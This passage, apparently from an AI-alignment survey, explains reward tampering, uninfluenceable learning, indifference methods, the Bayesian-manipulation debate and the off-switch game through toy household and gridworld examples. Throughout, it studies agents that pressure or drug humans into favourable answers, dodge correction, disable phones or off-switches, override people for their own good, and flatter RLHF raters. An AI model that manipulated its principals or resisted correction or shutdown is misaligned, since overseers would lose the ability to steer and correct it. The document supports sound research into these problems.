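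Armstrong and O'Rourke make the bar reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Only adults would have had one, so the robot no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands. Always checking ID would be a bad policy, with an expected reward of −1, but the robot only has to predict what would happen if it did. In practice, it gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are adults.

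The proof uses Good's result that free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected reward. This robot therefore still has a reason to learn how old its guests are. The only reason it doesn't check ID is that a check would lose it 1 point, while knowing a guest's age would gain it about a third of a point.

The robot does need to predict what would have happened. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that it can learn to do so if people respond the same way in the real world and the imagined one, though the calculation can take a lot of computing power. They also warn that an agent with no incentive to steer the answer may still have too strong an incentive to gather information, and might forcefully interrogate its user.

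A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method is no use if people want control over the agent in the actual world. Suppose the default policy is to stay switched off, and the owner comes home to a kitchen full of smoke and tells the robot to stop cooking. She would not have said this if the robot had been off, so her order does not change its goal and is at most evidence about what she would have wanted. Many necessary corrections are reactions to something the agent has done, and a default policy of doing nothing leaves these out.

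### Four cases on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual construction on a version of the child's career problem on a 4 × 3 grid. The agent can step north to collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Its father is one square to the west and its mother is two squares to the east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1.

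Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents. The standard agent takes the first answer it hears as correct, and if it never asks, it gives each of the two reward functions a 50% probability. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers also took the mother's answer as the true goal when they scored both agents. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. Each agent learned to follow its best policies, and the table gives the scores of those policies. BD means the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

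| What the agent believes | Standard agent's expected score | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| BB, BD, DB and DD, 1/4 each | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight north to the money. The standard agent walks to its mother, hears "banker" and walks back, because its rule doesn't make the banker function certain until she says so. The trip reduces its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, and the agent learns nothing new. This is a small example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

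In the second case, the standard agent chooses not to ask, like the child who kept quiet when both parents would have said "doctor". It does so because it expects 4.9 from the money if it asks nobody, but would score only 0.7 if it asked its father, the nearer parent. The money is worth nothing under the doctor function, so the agent's true score is −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope without asking and scores 0.9.

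Both agents ask in the third case, which illustrates the value of information. The standard agent's expected reward is 4.9 if it goes north without asking and 5.2 if it asks its father first. Half the time he says "doctor", and the agent collects a stethoscope worth 1 instead of money that would be worth nothing. The answer therefore adds 0.5 on average, and the two extra steps subtract 0.2.

But the father is the wrong parent to ask. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then brings back the wrong prize and scores −0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45, less than the true expected value of 4.9 from going for the money without asking anyone. The counterfactual agent takes two more steps to ask the mother instead and scores 5.0, only 0.1 more than it would get without asking. If she stood one square further away, it would expect 4.8 from asking her and would go straight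 for the money.

In the last case, the parents always agree. Both agents ask the father because he is closer, and both score 5.2. The counterfactual agent can learn from him because his answer reveals what the mother would have said.

All these scores can be calculated from the rules with simple arithmetic. The training runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies, though slowly in the third case. The comparison also depends on treating the mother as the true authority. If the designers had wanted the father's opinion, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third case would have been its true score. The counterfactual construction stops the agent from choosing whom to obey, but the designers still have to choose the right person.

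### Correcting the average

Unriggability is a condition on the average reward function, so a designer can also impose it by arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues describe how in an appendix. The designer chooses a default policy and works out the average reward function that the agent expects to finish with if it follows that policy. When the agent takes some other action, the method adds a correction to whichever reward function it ends up with:

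correction = expected average before the action − expected average after it.

The difference between two reward functions is itself a reward function, so the sum is well defined. With the correction, no action can change the expected average, so the process is unriggable.

Their example, adapted here to the household, shows the drawback. If the robot doesn't ask, its rule makes the dinner function certain. If it asks, the owner is equally likely to say "dinner" or "laundry", and her reply decides which function applies. The default policy is not to ask. The expected average is the dinner function before the question and half of each function after it. The correction is the first average minus the second, or ½ × dinner − ½ × laundry.

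| Owner's reply | Goal before the correction | Goal after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Dinner" | dinner | 1½ × dinner − ½ × laundry |
| "Laundry" | laundry | ½ × dinner + ½ × laundry |

The two corrected goals average out to the dinner function, as they should. But if the owner says "laundry", the robot ends up with an even mixture of the two functions. At the original payoffs of 10 for the right chore and 6 for the hedge, it heats some soup and runs a small wash, even though she has just told it what she wants. If she says "dinner", it gets a goal that subtracts points for clean clothes, so it would have a reason to dirty any that were already clean. Neither the owner nor the designer proposed such a goal. Armstrong and colleagues note that the method can produce reward functions that are not mixtures of the originals.

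Like other unriggable processes, the corrected process may still let an agent manipulate it as the chess player did. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that information left out of the calculation can also make such a process riggable again. The counterfactual process avoids this second problem because each environment has its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions.

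### Paying the agent not to mind

Another approach lets people change the agent's goal and compensates the agent for the change. Suppose the robot starts with the dinner function, and the owner may phone to switch it to the laundry function. With the slow washing machine, the robot expects a reward of 10 if she doesn't call and 7 if she does, so it has a reason to turn off the phone. If the designer adds a reward of 3 when she makes the switch, the robot expects 10 either way.

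Armstrong and O'Rourke call such payments corrective rewards. If R is the old function and R′ the new one, the payment is

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected by the old function from that point on, and V(R′) is what it now expects by the new one. They prove that the agent acts as the old function requires before the change and as the new one requires afterwards. Beforehand, the payment cancels anything it could gain or lose from the new function. Afterwards, the payment is in the past, and only the new function can affect its score.

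With this method, the household robot will no longer turn off the phone. The method belongs to a group called "indifference" methods, which includes the policy counterfactual and several others. A designer can use them without understanding all the details of a complicated reward function.

However, it won't keep the phone charged either. Until the owner calls, it acts exactly like a robot that cares only about dinner, so it wouldn't take even a minute to find out whether she would prefer laundry. The compensation removes its motive to prevent her answer, but also makes her answer worthless to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope later research will go beyond indifference and produce agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards.

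They also point out that compensation is unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its own corrective reward, so it has no reason to keep the mechanism that makes it safe. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole of V(R′), so that the agent keeps a small stake in the new function. This would make the mechanism more stable, and they think the agent would probably still behave as intended.

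The designer must also base the compensating reward on the right alternative future. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an agent with a shutdown button gets a reward for shutting down equal to what it expects once it has reached the button. Such an agent may still want to avoid the button. Suppose the household robot would get a reward of 10 by turning off the phone early but only 9 once it has stopped to answer. A compensating reward that brings its total up to 9 still leaves it better off with the phone off. The paper suggests matching what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

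Armstrong and O'Rourke have a different method for when people need real control. At the concert, the robot would earn 1 for serving an adult whose ID a human has checked, lose 1 for serving a checked teenager, and get nothing for serving anyone else. Only checked guests affect this reward, and the robot cannot rule out a check on any particular guest, so it acts as if a human will check everyone. It again gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The method requires that the robot cannot influence when the check happens or what it finds. If the robot could find out which guests had escaped the check, serving them would not affect its bar reward, whatever their age.

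### Judging the future by today's goal

The agent has a motive to steer because it scores its plans by the reward function it will have at the end. A designer can remove this motive by making the agent score every plan by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and say Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code.

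The result depends on whether the agent takes into account that its goal may change. Everitt and colleagues compare these cases in a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles.

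An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that scores plans by its current reward function gains nothing from this change. But if it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps the wrong goal. The robot that averaged its reward functions and declined to ask had the same fault, because it also judged its later actions by its current goal.

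The other version plans as if its present goal will control all its future actions, even though it won't. Because it plans without considering corrections, it has no reason to prevent one. In the gridworld, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The agent gets the correction only because the user is on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. An agent that tries to learn the intended reward function directly, as in the assistance game, would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew the user's correction was trustworthy.

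The household robot shows the same difference. With even odds and the original payoffs, the hedge is worth 6 under its current average. If the robot ignores the possibility that its goal will change, it expects to hedge whether or not it asks, so it won't ask if asking lowers its payoff at all. It will do the laundry if the owner walks in and tells it to, but it won't message her first. This design removes the robot's motive to steer her answer, but leaves all the initiative to her.

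Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a training method. Everitt and colleagues interpret earlier work as showing that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may produce agents that anticipate them. They add that agents that plan for several possible goals may be more careful about side effects. A robot that knows it may have to do the laundry later has a reason not to use up all the hot water on the dishes.

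Even the version that ignores changes is safe only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### What designers must settle in advance

None of these repairs ensures that the goal is good. The counterfactual construction would leave the smile-maximiser unchanged, because its learning process selects the same reward function under any default policy. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, who assess the learning process rather than the reward function.

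Koen Holtman, who raised the smile-maximiser objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, also worried that a process can count as uninfluenceable because the agent's prior rules out any influence, even if its actions do affect the answer. He thought this could lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour, but he could not find a simple example that made the problem clear. He would rather look first for ways to constrain the real environment, and turn to the agent's prior only as a backup.

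The gridworld provides a mild example. Suppose an agent is sure its parents agree, but the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It asks its father because he is closer, fetches the stethoscope and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent makes the same mistake, because it believes the father's answer reveals the mother's. Both learning processes are uninfluenceable given what the agents believe, and neither agent is trying to manipulate anyone.

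Armstrong and colleagues connect the need to define "asking" and "parent" in advance to the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something in the world. A counterfactual process also needs a default policy and a model of how people would have responded to it. If the designers get one of these wrong, they will want to change it while the agent is running, but allowing such changes would almost certainly make the process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

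Everitt and colleagues propose one way to combine the advantages. The agent would learn its goal through an uninfluenceable process, so it would still have a reason to ask. It would plan as if nobody would ever change that process, so it would have no motive to stop people from changing it. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the agent's present reward function. From then on, the agent would accept new goals from the user without trying to influence them, but it would no longer have a reason to ask for them. Everitt and colleagues leave turning such designs into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible to later work.

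## Would a correctly built Bayesian agent manipulate the human?

All these repairs are meant to prevent manipulation, but some researchers think the problem never arises if the designer uses Bayes' rule properly. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, who both work on AI alignment, made this argument to Armstrong in September 2016, in the comments under one of his forum posts.

The post was Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He criticized IRL and assistance games for including almost no account of how people behave. In an assistance game the human knows the reward function, and other versions add a little random noise to her choices. An agent that models her as perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what she does, can force her to confirm, in words or actions, that a reward function that is easy to maximize is the right one. Armstrong did not think that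 giving the agent many models of the human would help, because the agent would steer the choice between them in the same way.

### A preference that comes before the words

Christiano replied that the usual Bayesian approach has no such problem. The designer specifies how a person's preference affects what she says. That preference is hidden from the agent and fixed before its first action. Arbital describes the same set-up as a joint probability distribution over the robot's observations and the user's reward function. An agent that updates on such a model obeys the martingale condition, so it cannot expect any action to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

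In the slow washing machine example (10 for dinner, 7 for laundry and 6 for the hedge), suppose the owner is equally likely to want dinner or laundry. The robot can ask a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or pressure her into saying "dinner" regardless of which she wants.

| | Expects from a neutral question | Expects from leaning on her |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes any reply as its goal | 8.5 | 10 |
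| Bayesian robot that knows leaning works | 8.5 | 6 |
| Bayesian robot that thinks she always answers truthfully | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If a Bayesian robot knows that leaning works, it also knows that an answer of "dinner" obtained this way is no evidence of what she wants, so it would still be at 50–50 afterwards and would hedge. If it instead thinks she always answers truthfully, it will believe whatever she says, but it won't expect leaning to change her answer. Christiano found no case in between, and wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

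The argument is about motive, and it gives the owner limited protection. The robot that trusts her too much has no reason to pressure her, but also no reason to avoid doing so. If pressuring her were a minute quicker, the robot would do it, hear "dinner" and start cooking.

Christiano allowed two exceptions. A designer might write the update rule by hand instead of deriving it from a model of the person. Examples are the rule "if she says dinner, the dinner function has probability 1" and the rule in *Why we want unbiased learning processes* that makes an agent adopt a liking for heroin when it sees a look of ecstasy. Or the designer might use a model in which the agent's actions influence the person's preferences. Christiano didn't think anyone would do either.

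### Forty per cent likely to like heroin

In Taylor's numerical example, an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a human likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 to him if he does and −5 if he doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The AI expects him to report his preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not he has had a dose.

Giving him heroin without asking is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the AI doesn't. It could do better by asking first. He would say he likes heroin with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The AI would then be 73% sure that he does, and a dose would be worth about 2.3. If he said he doesn't, the AI would give him nothing. Asking is worth 0.44 × 2.3, or 1.0. Giving him a dose before the question would lower this by 1 and provide no extra information, because his report is equally reliable in the model with or without the dose.

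That part of the model is badly wrong. As Taylor acknowledged, a person who has just had heroin would probably say he likes it, whatever he thought before. But the AI doesn't know this, so it has no reason to use the drug to get that answer. The error would hurt him only if he had a dose for some other reason. If the AI then treated his reports as independent, two in a row in favour of heroin would raise its credence that he likes heroin from 40% to 91%.

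Armstrong objected that he was allowing the AI to predict what the heroin would do. Taylor then tried to reconstruct the agent he had in mind. It would have two models: P, which predicts accurately what the human will say, and Q, which interprets what he says as evidence about his preferences. It would score an action a by

score(a) = Σ P(r | a) × Q(U | r, a) × U(a),

where the sum runs over every report r and every reward function U. With her numbers, suppose P predicts that a person who has had heroin is certain to say he likes it. Q still treats this report as 80% reliable, so the AI expects to end up 73% sure, and it scores the injection at 2.3 instead of −1. This agent does force the answer. It expects its own probability to rise from 40% to 73%, which no agent with a single consistent model could expect.

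Taylor thought such an agent looked very odd and knew of nobody who had recommended it. Christiano agreed, arguing that if Q is a bad model, the agent will do badly anyway, and adding a second model won't fix that.

A system can come to resemble this agent without anyone proposing two models. When developers train a system by trial and error and score it with a fixed rule for interpreting people's ratings, the real raters take the place of P and the rule takes the place of Q. The system can learn which behaviour wins good ratings even if the rule makes no allowance for flattery. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that, without special measures, RLHF may lead a model to win raters over by flattery,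 by an air of authority or by hiding information. Christiano's argument covers agents that plan with an explicit model of the person, which a system trained this way need not have.

### "Likes it when forced"

Armstrong said that Taylor's reconstruction was not what he meant. His agent could assume only that people always choose what is best for them, and still predict correctly that someone who has had heroin will ask for more. It would reconcile the assumption with the prediction by concluding that people like heroin only if someone forces it on them. Similarly, if a robber points a gun at a man and orders him to say that he is perfectly happy, an observer who assumes perfect rationality concludes that the man enjoys being threatened, where a sensible observer would conclude that he is lying.

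Suppose the agent has watched many people decline heroin when left alone and ask for more once they have had it. One explanation is that they dislike heroin, so a forced dose is worth −5 to them, and addiction makes them ask for more. The other is that they are perfectly rational and a forced dose is worth 5 to them. If the agent gives the second explanation probability r, it values a forced dose at 5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5, which is positive when r is above one half. Watching more people won't change r, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the designer assumes perfect rationality, r is 1.

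This agent injects people with heroin because it already believed, falsely, that they like being forced to take it. It doesn't expect the injection to change that belief, so it isn't manipulating its own beliefs, and Christiano's argument still holds. Christiano would say the agent has a misspecified model, and he agreed with Armstrong that a good model is very hard to build.

Armstrong later worked out a version of the argument inside the assistance game. In the household example, suppose the owner wants laundry, but the robot could first manipulate her, for example with a trick, a drug or propaganda. She would then spend the evening pursuing dinner. The variable m is 1 if the robot manipulates her and 0 if not. The robot can predict what she will do in both cases, and has to decide what that behavior shows about her preferences.

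It could conclude that she wants laundry and that her behaviour after the manipulation is a mistake. To do so, it must recognise which of its own actions are manipulative, and if it could do that there would be no problem to solve. It could instead conclude that she wants whatever she is pursuing at the time, in which case its first move sets its goal and the learning process is riggable. Or it could give her the compound reward function

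m × dinner + (1 − m) × laundry.

The original game doesn't allow this function, because its rewards depend only on the current state and the latest actions. If the designer lets rewards depend on complete histories, the function is fixed from the start and the robot only has to discover it. Armstrong accepted that the robot is then technically immune to bias. But the owner doesn't have the preference this function describes, and in practice the robot still decides whether she pursues dinner or laundry. With the slow washing machine, it expects a reward of 10 if it manipulates her and 7 if it doesn't.

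Those two figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so ½ × m × dinner + (1 − m) × laundry fits her behaviour equally well. Under that function, manipulation is worth 5 and leaving her alone is worth 7. The robot can't learn the right scale from her behaviour, because she never chooses whether to be manipulated. The robot makes that choice, using a scale that comes from its prior.

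A designer could choose the scales so that the robot is indifferent, much as compensating rewards do. But the robot would have to tell compound preferences from simple ones, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. For example, the mirror image of the compound above is laundry if manipulated and dinner otherwise. If those two are treated as simple, a plain wish for laundry becomes a compound of them, the mirror image if manipulated and the original if not. A prior in favour of simple explanations might help, but Armstrong was not sure that it would favour the right one. A model of a drugged person as an opioid maximiser, for example, is much simpler than a model of the actual person.

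### Wants and mistakes in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this doubt into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. An observer sees only her policy, π = p(R), and tries to infer both R and p from it.

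Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. If the owner cooks every evening, she may want dinner and be good at getting it, want to avoid dinner and be as bad as possible at avoiding it, or want nothing and cook by reflex. An observer can reduce the ambiguity in ordinary IRL by watching the person in other environments, but this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

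The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with one extra step, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum because a program can build each of them from the policy in a few lines:

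- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

A reasonable pair of planner and reward function probably has to be longer. For example, it must specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price this person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Even if the observer found the right pair, reversing both parts would give a pair of almost the same length with the opposite goal.

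The results about the absurd pairs hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short, but it is a conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence of how much people's judgements of rationality vary. They don't claim that the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building some into the agent.

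One of their examples shows what information such an assumption might use. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but her action fits both. An observer who could inspect the algorithm in her head might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have to know what the parts of the algorithm mean.

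Taylor had made the same point in a comment on the 2016 post, before this paper existed. People may like apples, or they may dislike them and irrationally act as if they liked them, and no amount of data could distinguish the two cases. The theorem shows how much work the Bayesian approach leaves to the designer. A model in which preferences cause words needs the probability of each reply given each preference, and those probabilities are the planner. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate such a model has to be. They write that if small errors could ruin the inference, the whole framework would seem ill-fated, since nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour.

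*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and investigates two ways to learn the planner using extra information or assumptions. The learner can first watch people do tasks whose reward it already knows, which reveals how they plan. Or it can assume that people are fairly good at what they do and look for a planner close to the optimal one. The household robot might use the first method by watching its owner play a card game that she is plainly trying to win, but it would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when she does the housework.

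### Taking over for her own good

A correct model of the owner would not remove every motive to manipulate her. Suppose the robot knows that she wants the laundry done, which is worth 7, and that she procrastinates, so on her own she will do only half of it, worth 3.5. If the robot could take control of her decisions, through propaganda or something more drastic, it could make her finish the laundry and raise the value from 3.5 to 7. The robot gains by overriding her even though it is right about her preference, that preference never changes, and its own beliefs stay the same.

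Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any human who is not fully rational, in a simple model where the agent can replace the human's policy. They call it the darker side of an argument that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person. In their terms, an action overrides the human when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. The definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make her more rational also counts as an override.

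They add that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate her even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose the agent gives a small probability ε to a twisted reward function, under which she wants whatever the agent makes her pursue. The agent can then make her pursue something very easy. On a scale from 0 to 10, with ε at 1%, leaving her to the laundry is worth 7. Overriding her is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × x, where x is how well her new behaviour serves her real preference. That is more than 7 only if x is above 6.97. With a bounded scale and a small ε, the agent will override her only when she loses almost nothing by her real preference. If the easy goal could be worth thousands, the agent would accept much larger harms.

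The natural reply is that the owner would hate to be controlled by a robot, and a good model of her would include this. Arbital suggests something similar for the robot that avoids its user. If someone asked the user whether the robot should dodge her so that she couldn't correct it, she would obviously say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where to deliver. Learned preferences then act as robust instructions about how to behave. The owner's objection would rule out the takeover if the robot gave it enough weight. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

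### A preference that moves

Christiano's argument assumes that the human's preference exists before the agent acts and doesn't change. He didn't expect anyone to build the exceptions, which include an agent whose actions help cause the preference. Carroll and colleagues argue that real people's preferences can be influenced in this way. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order a burger. Even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted on both days, it still has to decide which preference to follow.

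They model such cases with a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step the agent's action can change the world and θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. A Bayesian agent can treat θ as one more hidden part of the world and track it perfectly. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with the main difficulty, because the designer must still decide which θ's reward function to use to evaluate each moment.

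In their example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he later becomes a believer, but once he is a believer he always wants to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his natural reward function, and each later one scores 100 by the believer's. An agent that adds up his satisfaction as he experiences it is 100 ahead after three exposures, so its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

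Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Who scores each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Can reward the agent for changing her |
| Final reward | The person she ends up as | Ignores all her earlier selves, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
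| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | The designer has to defend the choice |
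| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward comes closest to the Bayesian picture of a preference fixed at the start, and it seems the most likely to remove the motive to influence people. It would protect Bob if he began in his natural state, but if he began as a believer and later drifted away, the agent would convert him back. The agent can also push people away from the very preferences it is trying to satisfy. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An agent that scores outcomes by his original ambition encourages him to write, and it keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate writing, even though each further step scores −10 by his current preferences.

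The natural-shifts objective resembles the counterfactual learning process in which the agent stays switched off by default, so the agent cannot change how it is judged by changing the person. This objective fails for Derek too. Without the agent, he would have kept his ambition, so the agent makes him a poet and ignores his later unhappiness.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. It allows the agent to influence someone only if every self that person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the agent doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

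These are toy cases with numbers chosen to make a point, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The choice between objectives may also depend on facts outside the formalism, since a different story with the same numbers can make the agent's influence look welcome. Carroll and colleagues found no objective that worked in all their cases, even though they assumed that the agent knew every reward function and how each action would change the person, so the difficulty doesn't come from the agent's ignorance. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

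### Which preferences exist in advance

The two sides hardly differ on the mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues write that nobody can manipulate an uninfluenceable learning process, and that learning a reward function in this way is akin to Bayesian updating. Taylor understood CIRL to be uninfluenceable by design, because it treats the human's reward function as a historical fact. Armstrong answered in 2016 that most proposals for learning values don't have this property once someone fills in the details. He said he was avoiding the Bayesian approach because he had not seen a decent proposal for it. Christiano replied that if Armstrong's real objection was to the model of the human, he should say so, because that would be a more direct criticism of IRL.

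They disagree about whether there is a suitable fact about people for the agent to discover. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, another forum post about this formalism, set out both positions. An optimist asks why anyone would consider a learning process that doesn't treat a person's true values as already settled. A pessimist answers that her deepest values don't exist yet. She will construct them by reflecting over time, so any model in which they come before her behaviour will learn the wrong ones. Another commenter disagreed with the pessimist, arguing that the values are implicit in the algorithm her brain is already running and that some form of Occam's razor should pick out the natural interpretation of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument counts against using Occam's razor this way, at least if simplicity is measured by program length.

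The first commenter also distinguished narrow values, such as whether a person is having a nice time and is in control of her AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should turn out in the long run. Many narrow values probably already exist when the agent starts work, so something like IRL could recover them. In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, someone who had worked on IRL similarly described such algorithms as a way to learn people's shorter-term, practical preferences. According to Christiano, Stuart Russell seemed to think that people also have preferences about how to think through moral questions, and that an agent could learn these and then do the thinking as people would wish. Christiano found this reasonable, but said he might have misunderstood Russell.

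The household robot's question is narrow. If its owner left home wanting clean shirts, her reply can report that preference but not change it, and a robot with a decent model of her has no motive to influence her answer. But if she asks the same robot whether she should retire early, what she ends up wanting may depend on how the conversation goes.

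## Deferring to the human, and what happens when little is left to learn

A robot can ask for permission as well as instructions. It announces a plan, and its owner either allows it or stops it. A veto, like any other answer, is evidence of what she values, so a robot that is unsure of its reward function should expect to gain by allowing one. This matters for safety because people want to be able to switch off a machine that is going wrong, and a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Alignment researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

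### A veto as an answer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering one action, and only the human knows how much it is worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the household robot finds a stack of papers on the kitchen table. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −8 if the owner still needs them, and the robot assigns each case a probability of one half.

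- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an owner who always decides correctly is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because her veto replaces the −8 with a 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident of one. They call the result exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative value.

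The robot has to treat the veto as information, though. If it models the owner's use of the switch as a random event, waiting gives it only a chance of earning the 1 it could earn by acting, so it has no reason to wait and some reason to disable the switch. The agent that averaged its goals and avoided the answer made the same mistake.

### An owner who sometimes gets it wrong

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she needs the papers. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e, or 5 − 9e. This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when e is 4/9. The robot should therefore wait if the owner is wrong less than about 44% of the time.

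The agent can be this tolerant only because it knows so little itself. If it looks through the stack and finds mostly old flyers, the figures change quickly.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
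| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |

In the last row, a delay that lowers the payoff by 0.1 is enough to make the robot act without asking, even if its owner never makes a mistake.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge how well it is doing, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a car that wrongly thought a competent adult was as unreliable as a toddler would refuse to defer to the adult for the same reason.

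They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if lightning hit the switch as often as she overrules it. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, and it shrinks with the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is almost certain of the value has little to set against the risk of her mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever it believes and however the human errs.

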